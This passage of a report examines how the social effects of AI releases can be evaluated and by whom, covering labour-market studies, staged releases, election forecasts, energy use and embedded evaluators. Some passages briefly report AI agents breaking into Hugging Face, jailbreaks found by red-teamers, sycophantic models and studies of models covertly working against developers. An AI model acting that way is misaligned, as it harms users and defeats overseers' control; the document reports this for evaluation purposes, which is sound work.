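Google could have run a small trial of the search changes that cut traffic to Turkish news outlets, because it controlled the changes and could count each outlet's visits. Effects on jobs or elections are harder for chatbot developers to foresee, because they depend on how many people adopt a model, which other models those people could use, and how employers, schools and governments respond. Weidinger and colleagues add that economies and societies are complex and noisy, which makes it hard to pick out the effect of any one system.

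Rival models make society-wide effects even harder to estimate. Suppose 2 million office workers take up a new model, but 1.8 million of them switch from a competitor that did the job almost as well. Only 200,000 have started using AI because of the release. National employment figures would reflect the effects of both models, with no way to separate them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, the economy may depend on it so heavily that changing it is very difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that early evidence is weak because a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only as people build it into products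 and use it widely.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but one of the best-known studies of young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI did not appear until August 2025. By then, close to half of American workers were using generative AI. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring of young workers generative AI caused.

Collingridge thought society should put less effort into forecasting and more into keeping technologies easy to change. A hospital could follow this advice by making sure its staff can still work without an AI assistant.

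A forecaster might realistically estimate a range of effects for a whole class of models, or identify a mechanism, such as firms giving AI the tasks they used to give junior staff. Estimating what one release will add is much harder, because it means comparing a future with that model to one in which people use the alternatives.

### Which jobs are exposed

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the best-known forecast for a class of models, came out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 percent. Two of its four authors worked at OpenAI and another was affiliated with the company.

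They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. Human judges and GPT-4 decided whether a language model could at least halve the time a task took without lowering its quality. If so, the task was "exposed". One of their measures, called β, gives half weight to tasks that would also need extra software built around the model. For an occupation with 20 tasks, of which six are exposed to the model alone and eight more would need such software, the score is:

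β = (6 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 20 = 0.5, or 50 percent

Exposure does not show whether jobs will disappear. If ten translators each double their output, their agency needs only five of them to do the same work. But if lower prices bring in three times as much work, it needs 15.

The method also assumes that a job is the sum of its tasks. A manager's job, for example, may depend on trust and judgement that no list of tasks captures. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the forecasters conceding that their analysis would be largely invalid if this assumption were wrong.

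### What happened to young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared these scores with payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups.

They found no mass displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

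For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups therefore ended about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This figure is unrelated to the 19 percent of workers in the 2023 forecast.

Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. If AI caused the decline, the scores identified the right occupations but not which workers in them would be affected, because everyone in an occupation gets the same score. The decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and no one can tell from a list of tasks whether a firm will cut hiring or dismiss workers.

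Data from after release were more informative. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the model. For each standard deviation increase in handing over tasks in an occupation, employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less. Working with the model had no clear relationship with their employment growth. OpenAI could not have measured this in 2022, because it depends on how people later chose to use chatbots.

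Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's causal effect. The table shows how adjusting for other possible causes changes the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Adjustment | Difference for workers aged 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
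| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, but it's unclear whether researchers should do it. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is better. But if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

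The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national gap between the most and least exposed fifths, since it contains few very small firms and a larger share of exposed jobs than the country as a whole. By 2024, that gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey. The survey estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

### Was it remote work?

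The main rival explanation is that working from home made junior staff less attractive to hire. They need more supervision than experienced staff, and they learn partly by sitting near people who know the job. If supervision and learning are both harder when everyone is at home, a firm may prefer to hire experienced staff.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Rankings of jobs by these two traits have a correlation of 0.77, so a study that measures only one trait can easily attribute the other's effect to it.

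Lambert and Schindler illustrate the remote-work result with financial analysts, who work remotely much more than average, and construction carpenters, who do so much less. By 2025, the share of new hires who were junior rather than senior had fallen by about five percentage points among financial analysts, relative to carpenters. AI exposure predicted a fall of similar size when they analysed it alone. When they analysed AI exposure and remote work together, the remote-work effect remained and most of the AI effect disappeared.

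The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause. Harvard economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The article also describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that linked remote work, but not AI, to rising unemployment among young graduates. Economist Joshua Mask's working paper, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), also found no consistent harm from AI exposure.

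Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer part of this well. Adjusting for remote work barely reduces the gap in their data, and exposed jobs that can't be done from home also show weak growth for young people. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of junior hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. Also, one team defined "junior" by position and the other by age.

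The fall's early start also doesn't show that AI had no effect later. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, so some of the fall after 2020 was a return to normal. But by late 2022 the gap was back to roughly its pre-pandemic level, and it then widened by about 17 more points.

The two causes may also reinforce each other. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks that a machine could take over. If that is right, it may not be possible to attribute a definite share of the decline to each cause.

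Government records offer some evidence that AI has contributed to a fall in young workers' employment. According to the US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI. The paper compares industries rather than occupations, so it provides a partly independent check on studies that compare occupations. However, industries that are highly exposed to AI may also have a lot of remote work, which could explain some of the fall.

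The evidence on unemployment is different. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites research by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute reports that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not responsible, since graduates are more exposed to it.

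These findings are compatible with a real decline in exposed jobs. A graduate who can't find programming work and becomes a shop manager still counts as employed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. An evaluator who decided in 2022 to track graduate unemployment would have seen little change, but tracking hiring in exposed occupations would have given cause for alarm.

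### How reliable are the scores?

Exposure scores are also weak as forecasts because they depend on which model assigns them. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) applied the 2023 rules to the same tasks. Their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The gaps were largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work.

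Scores based on different methods also disagree. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which the methods often led to contradictory conclusions. Combining measures may help. Lund and colleagues cite research in which no single measure predicted unemployment risk well, but five earlier measures together explained about 30 percent of the differences in that risk between occupations.

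The scores seem to predict where people will use AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares several measures with workers' reports of using AI and finds that the 2023 scores track adoption closely. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds that its index partly reflects digital work in general but retains some predictive value after accounting for other digital tools. A developer could reasonably use such scores before release to choose which occupations to watch, but they are much less suitable for predicting how many jobs a model will create or destroy.

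Asking employers could fill part of this gap. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked whether they would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Half of the managers, chosen at random, were asked about standardised tasks, and the rest were asked about tasks that needed judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers in the second group were less willing to use AI, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

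Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of entry-level staff. They expected to hire fewer experienced workers too, although the researchers had predicted that managers would expect to hire more of them.

Developers could run a similar survey before a release and describe to managers what the new model can do. Unlike a list of tasks, the survey would provide evidence about how firms intend to respond. But managers may not act on their intentions, and the German survey covered AI in general, so its results can't be used to estimate what any one model would add.

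### GPT-2 and staged release

A developer can also release a system gradually and watch what happens. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model. It announced the model in February but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

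Meanwhile, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version about a quarter of its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In November, OpenAI reported that it had so far found no strong evidence of misuse.

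During the nine months, researchers had time to study how believable GPT-2's text was and how someone might abuse it. They had much less evidence about its effects on society, because few people used it and running it took some technical skill. Finding little misuse among those users could not show what would happen once hundreds of millions of people had a chatbot on their phones.

OpenAI also didn't control the technology for the whole period. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full-size model, two researchers published their own version of it. From then on, anyone could get a model of that size, whatever OpenAI learned from its own release.

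A company with a popular chatbot could learn more today by releasing a new model in randomly chosen regions first. Comparing regions would capture some effects on people who don't use the model, such as job seekers who compete with those who do. But a trial of a few months would be too short to show most changes in hiring, and people in the waiting regions could use a rival's model. The trial would also expose the first regions to any harm, so it is an early stage of release and can't show the effects beforehand.

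### Forecasts about the 2024 elections

Before the many national elections of 2024, some commentators warned that AI-generated content would overwhelm voters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* criticises predictions that such content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. It compares them with earlier claims that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, which also proved too simple. In both cases, people assumed that a technology would have an effect because it could.

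Later studies found AI content in many campaigns but no such collapse. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections that year. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For example, candidates had used AI to translate speeches.

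The forecasters were largely right that AI would make convincing fakes cheap to produce. They paid too little attention to whether enough voters would see the fakes, believe them and vote differently. People could already mislead voters with old photographs or selective editing, so cheaper fakes added less than the warnings implied.

The later studies also have limits. Meta's figure includes only content that its fact-checkers rated, and one fake released the night before a close vote could matter more than thousands that nobody shares. The studies are therefore evidence against predictions of collapse in 2024, but they can't rule out smaller effects, or larger ones from newer models.

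### Simulating a population

Another idea is to build an artificial society in which language models play the citizens, then introduce the new technology and see what happens. Like simulated users, these citizens have to resemble real people.

In 2024, a team led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford University ran one of the most thorough checks. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The models matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, about 69 percent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time, so the models were about 85 percent as accurate as the people (69 ÷ 81).

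This is impressive for a survey of opinions, but society-wide effects also depend on how people influence each other. A simulation might correctly predict a manager's views on AI but not what she would do after her main competitor cut half its junior staff. Small errors in simulating each person could also add up if the simulated people react to one another.

A better check would be to simulate a change that has already happened. Researchers could give a simulation the job market conditions of November 2022 and use it to predict junior hiring in 2026. They would have to use a model trained only on older text, since a newer model's training data may include the outcome. A developer would need several correct predictions before relying on the method to decide whether to release a model. Until then, simulations are more useful for suggesting mechanisms to look for than for estimating the size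 of an effect.

### Energy per request and total demand

Environmental effects are easier to start measuring, because engineers can run a finished model on the intended hardware and record the electricity used for each request. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion requests a day would use 240 megawatt-hours. The median doesn't reflect how much the most demanding requests use, so the total could be much higher.

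Total energy use also depends on how many requests people make and what they ask for. Suppose a new model uses half as much energy per request, but its speed and low price lead people to make three times as many requests. Total energy use then rises by 50 percent (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), even though the test before release correctly showed that each request uses less. Requests that set an AI agent working for an hour could raise the total further.

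Weidinger and colleagues recommend checking early figures, such as energy per request, against actual local effects. A data centre's impact depends on the local electricity grid, water supply and ecosystem, and includes the social and economic consequences for people who live there. A developer who knows where its data centres are can estimate some of these effects before release and publish a range of estimates for low, medium and high demand.

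Even a good estimate of a new model's total effect would not show how much the model adds. If people switch to it from a less efficient rival, its data centres will use more electricity while the industry as a whole uses less.

### The effect of a single release

The same arithmetic applies to the 2 million office workers. If the old model saved each user 2 hours a week and the new one saves 2.2, the new model saves 4.4 million hours a week in total. But the 1.8 million who switched gain only 0.2 hours each, or 360,000 hours, and the 200,000 new users gain 2.2 hours each, or 440,000. The release therefore adds 800,000 hours a week, less than a fifth of the 4.4 million.

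To make this estimate before release, a developer would have to know how many users will switch from a rival and how much better the new model is at those users' work. Tests can help with the second. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* finds that changes in exposure between AI generations track adoption better than the level of exposure does. A developer could score its old and new models on the same tasks and look for occupations where scores rise sharply. It would need to use the same judges for both, because disagreement between judges could easily be larger than the improvement.

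The number of new users is harder to predict, and rivals may respond to the release by cutting prices or releasing their own models sooner. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) warns that records of actual use can understate what AI could do in industries slow to adopt it. A forecast based on how a hospital or law firm uses today's models could therefore be far too low if the next model leads that organization to change how it works.

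A developer estimating the effects of a small upgrade can at least start from what happened with the previous version. A model far ahead of its competitors has no close precedent, so estimates will be least reliable for the releases that could change society most.

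## Who should evaluate what?

A developer would need figures from rivals, employers and government statisticians to estimate what a release adds. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed dividing the work of evaluation, since no single organisation can see all of an AI system's effects.

In this three-layer scheme, model developers are mainly responsible for evaluating the capability layer, because they control the model and know the most about it. Application developers, who build products on a model, are best placed to evaluate human interaction, because they can see how people use those products. Governments and other third parties, such as groups representing users, are often best placed to study systemic effects, because they know fields such as finance or public health, can draw on public data, and can track effects for years.

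All of them keep some duty at every layer. Outside auditors have good reasons to run capability tests too, and a firm that changes a model's filters should test the result. But organisations that share a duty can pass it to each other. If a companion chatbot isolates its users, the model's maker can blame the character that the app's maker created, and the app's maker can blame the text that the model produced.

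### Data, skill, interests and power

Being "best placed" could mean having the data, having the skill, having nothing to gain from a good result, or being able to act on a bad one. These are often true of different organisations.

Companies hold much of the data, even for the systemic layer. Weidinger and colleagues themselves say that usage records put application developers in a key position to study systemic effects, which is in tension with having third parties lead that work. Governments have employment and health records, but these seldom show who used which chatbot.

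Large developers have staff who can analyse millions of conversations, while a five-person app company may have nobody who has designed a user study. Universities have people who can design one, but outsiders are often short of time. For example, three outside researchers investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

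Companies also have the most to gain from a good result. A model developer wants to release its model, and an app maker may earn more from users who can't stop talking to its chatbot. University researchers have less at stake, although dramatic findings are easier to publish. But a researcher who finds a problem can only publish it, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update in about a day.

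Weidinger and colleagues address part of this conflict by arguing that different people should develop and evaluate a model. Developers who run a test repeatedly will start training their models to pass it, so the tests that assure the public of safety should stay hidden from them. They also argue that standards for acceptable performance are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions, such as expert groups or democratic bodies. A developer can therefore lead on capability testing without running the final tests alone or setting its own pass mark.

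### A companion app built on another firm's model

Suppose a small company sells a companion app to 200,000 people. It rents the model from a large developer and writes the instructions that give the companion a name, a personality and a memory. The developer then updates the model, the companion's replies become warmer, and people spend longer in the app. Four organisations might try to find out whether users have become more emotionally reliant on the companion.

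| Organisation | What it could see | What it would probably miss | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the new model's replies differ from the old one's, and perhaps the text the app sends | Users' ages, payments and time in the app | Change the model or stop supplying it |
| App maker | Each user's history, hours and complaints | How the model's training changed, and users' lives away from the app | Rewrite the instructions, limit use or contact users |
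| Regulator | Complaints, and several apps' records if the law lets it demand them | Harm that nobody reports or records | Order changes or restrict the app |
| University | Volunteers' friendships and moods over a year | Conversations that users don't share, and most of the heaviest users | Publish |

If 2 percent of an app's 200,000 users spend over three hours a day in it, the app maker can identify all 4,000 of them. But it may well regard them as its best customers, and it can't tell from its records whether they have stopped seeing their friends. A university could ask them, but a random sample of 500 users would include only about ten of them.

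The app maker and the university could do much better together. The app maker could give the update to a random half of its users first, then invite heavy and light users from both halves to join the university's study. With participants' consent, the university could link their answers to the app's records and compare the halves to see what the update had changed. A regulator could require the app maker to take part, and the model maker could keep the old model available during the study.

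### Firms that do both, and open-weight models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each make models and run chatbots, so under the 2023 scheme the same company leads the evaluation of both capability and human interaction. This lets the company connect a change in training with a change in users' behaviour, but it also removes a possible critic. An app maker that loses customers after a bad update has good reason to complain to its supplier, while a product team inside the same company may be under pressure to keep quiet.

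Rival companies can do some of the critic's work. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic found some sycophancy in most of the models it tested and had concerns about GPT-4o. Competitors have the skill to test each other's models and no wish to flatter each other, but they may be too keen to find fault. The exchange covered only the models' behaviour, since neither company would readily show a rival its users' conversations.

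Makers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone can download a model and run it. The makers receive no records from those copies and cannot recall them. But outsiders can examine such a model more closely than one they can only send messages to. Kirk and colleagues could adjust Llama 3.1's warmth from the inside because Meta had published its weights.

A company that builds an app on an open-weight model has the usage records and can lead the evaluation of human interaction, as Weidinger and colleagues propose. If someone runs an AI companion on their own laptop, nobody else sees the conversations, and only a survey of the public is likely to detect the effects. The maker of an open-weight model therefore has to do its share of the evaluation before release. It can test the model with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and pay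 for independent studies with volunteers.

### Research access to usage data

Outsiders can study human interaction with AI in more depth if companies give them access to usage records. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot that it believes was the first to let external researchers run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. A Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR each chose its own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

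Claude read the conversations so that no researcher had to, as a language model did in Phang and colleagues' study of ChatGPT. The teams saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, company secrets and information that would help people misuse Claude, but had no other say over the findings.

The Stanford team found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. The Oxford team found that people were more positive when Claude was warm. Warm replies may cheer people up, but Claude may also reply more warmly to people who are already cheerful, and percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

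Because of the privacy protections, nobody could read the conversations to check whether a badly worded question had sorted them into misleading categories. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Huang used, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data, which contain less casual and creative use. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run, so it may be hard to expand.

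Anthropic states in an appendix that the pilot left out business customers and anyone who reaches Claude through another company's product. If the companion app in the example ran on Claude, none of its conversations would have been in the data. That is a serious gap for research on emotional reliance, because companion apps are often other companies' products.

### Legal protection for outside testers

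People who test a chatbot without the company's permission can lose their accounts, or even face a legal claim, because terms of use usually forbid the attempts to get round safeguards that make such tests useful. Researchers have asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report problems responsibly. Many software companies already make similar promises to security researchers.

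A safe harbour would protect groups such as Common Sense Media, whose testers posed as teenagers, but it would not give them any data. They still couldn't find out how many alerts ChatGPT sends to real parents.

A contract can give an evaluator both access and protection, but the evaluator often gives up control over what it publishes. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous.

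Employees who talk to evaluators may also need protection. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who saw colleagues fired are likely to be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

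### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

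Other evaluators at Anthropic get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports, and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI has agreed to a narrower arrangement, in which four organisations examine its models and safeguards. It named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises all four. In the table, "alignment" means how far a model does what its developers intend.

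| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like access for six people; no veto on findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Scope of the monitoring study not yet agreed |
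| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Every subject in the table concerns the model or the company's controls over it. Anthropic doesn't give METR access to customer data, so even the evaluators with the best access can't study whether users are becoming attached to Claude. Under the 2023 scheme, third parties lead the evaluation of systemic effects, but companies have mostly invited them to check capabilities and safeguards.

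Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI can approve Transluce's staff, refuse requests for more access and ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the report. Transluce can disclose what OpenAI refused, and will send the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.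 The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the studies but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, also criticises OpenAI's control over the terms.

Independence is also a problem at Anthropic, which says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

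### Public bodies and the unpublished NIST exercise

Government evaluators don't rely on AI companies for business, but they usually need the companies' cooperation. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, as SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports.

The UK's AI Security Institute has worked at two layers. It helped run Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial with a relationship-seeking chatbot, and also tests models' capabilities and safeguards. In its tests of GPT-5.5, experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and other outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken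 state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on the word of OpenAI and testers working for it.

Politics can limit public evaluation too. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of NIST's ARIA programme. Their targets included Meta's Llama and a tool that generates video avatars. They found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on an investigation by *WIRED*. For example, Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati.

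The teams worked from a NIST list of risks that included disinformation and unhealthy emotional bonds with AI. They reportedly found some of the list's categories too vague to use, a finding that would have been worth sharing with other evaluators.

NIST never published the report. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the motive is unconfirmed. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration called for the same kind of testing but also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework.

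A government can therefore influence which harms its evaluators look for as well as what they publish. This matters most at the systemic layer, where Weidinger and colleagues rely on public bodies and where harms such as misinformation are politically contested. Public evaluators need a right to publish that ministers can't override, much like the one METR has at Anthropic. Funding several bodies, some of them outside government, would also make it harder for one administration to stop the work.

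### Who should pay, and who should judge?

Some people would make developers pay for evaluation at all three layers. Developers profit from the models and create the risks, and most of the people who could study the effects have far less money. In the CNBC report, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay evaluators and argues that they need a viable business model. But evaluators who depend on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, avoids this problem but leaves evaluators dependent on donors.

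Developers could pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its examiner, METR. US national banks pay fees that fund their main supervisor, which decides whom to send. AI companies could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their revenue. App makers should contribute too, since they also profit, but a flat fee could ruin a small one.

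Developers should still measure social effects even if, as the opposite view holds, they should not judge them. They have an interest in the answer, and nobody elected them to decide how much loneliness or unemployment is acceptable, which is a good reason to take the final judgement away from them. But without OpenAI's and Anthropic's own studies, the public would know much less about how often users show signs of attachment, and a company forbidden to study such effects can't be blamed for missing them.

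Companies that study themselves can keep bad news private, as OpenAI did with its internal findings on relationship advice. Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that they may also choose not to look. Developers and app makers could instead be required to record agreed signs of harm and share the records with evaluators they did not choose. In the companion app example, the app maker would report how many people spend over three hours a day with their companion, the university would find out what happens to them, and a public body would decide how much harm is too much.

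## What do laws require to be evaluated?

A regulator can make the company behind a companion app hand over its records of heavy use only if a law gives the regulator that power. Most laws now applying to chatbots impose other duties. A company may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, keep a written procedure for users who mention suicide, or report accidents to a government office. It can do all of this without learning how its product affects people. A duty to evaluate goes further by requiring the company to find out something it does not already know.

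### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model, and report serious incidents.

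The legal term "systemic risk" does not correspond to the systemic layer. The definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Help with making a biological weapon could qualify, though much of the evidence about it comes from the capability layer. A slow decline of trust in the news belongs to the systemic layer, but it qualifies only if someone can tie it to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

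A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The Act still binds Meta, so the company has to show that it complies in another way.

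### Which harms the Code covers

The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Harmful manipulation comes closest to covering the upper two layers, users and society. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It mentions multi-turn conversations, so a developer that scored only single replies would have trouble defending its tests. But the definition may not cover a companion chatbot that gradually isolates a lonely user, because the chatbot is not obviously distorting anything strategically and it affects one ordinary person.

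Emotional reliance could still be covered, because signatories also have to look for risks beyond the four. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, told Besliu (2025), in *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*, that companies behind popular chatbots such as ChatGPT must therefore assess risks to public mental health.

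He is right that they have to consider the subject. Whether they must analyse emotional reliance is less clear, because a risk counts only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could point out that people grew attached to Replika before modern language models existed. A regulator could answer that newer models are far more convincing in conversation, and that the Code treats a large number of users as a source of risk in itself.

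### Compulsory model tests and optional user studies

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before it puts a model on the market. It has some choice of evaluation method. The Code's examples include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something, as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did.

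Developers must also gather information from sources other than model tests. The Code lists eight methods for this, from web searches and literature reviews to surveys and interviews with members of the public about a model's effects on them. The list ends with "and/or", so a developer could skip the surveys if it can argue that searches and literature reviews were appropriate to the risk.

The standards for model evaluations are stricter. Results must be reproducible and have external validity, which the Code defines as a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Developers must also try to match the setting in which people will use the model, for example by giving it the same tools. These are good requirements, but a developer can meet them without checking what users do with the model's answers.

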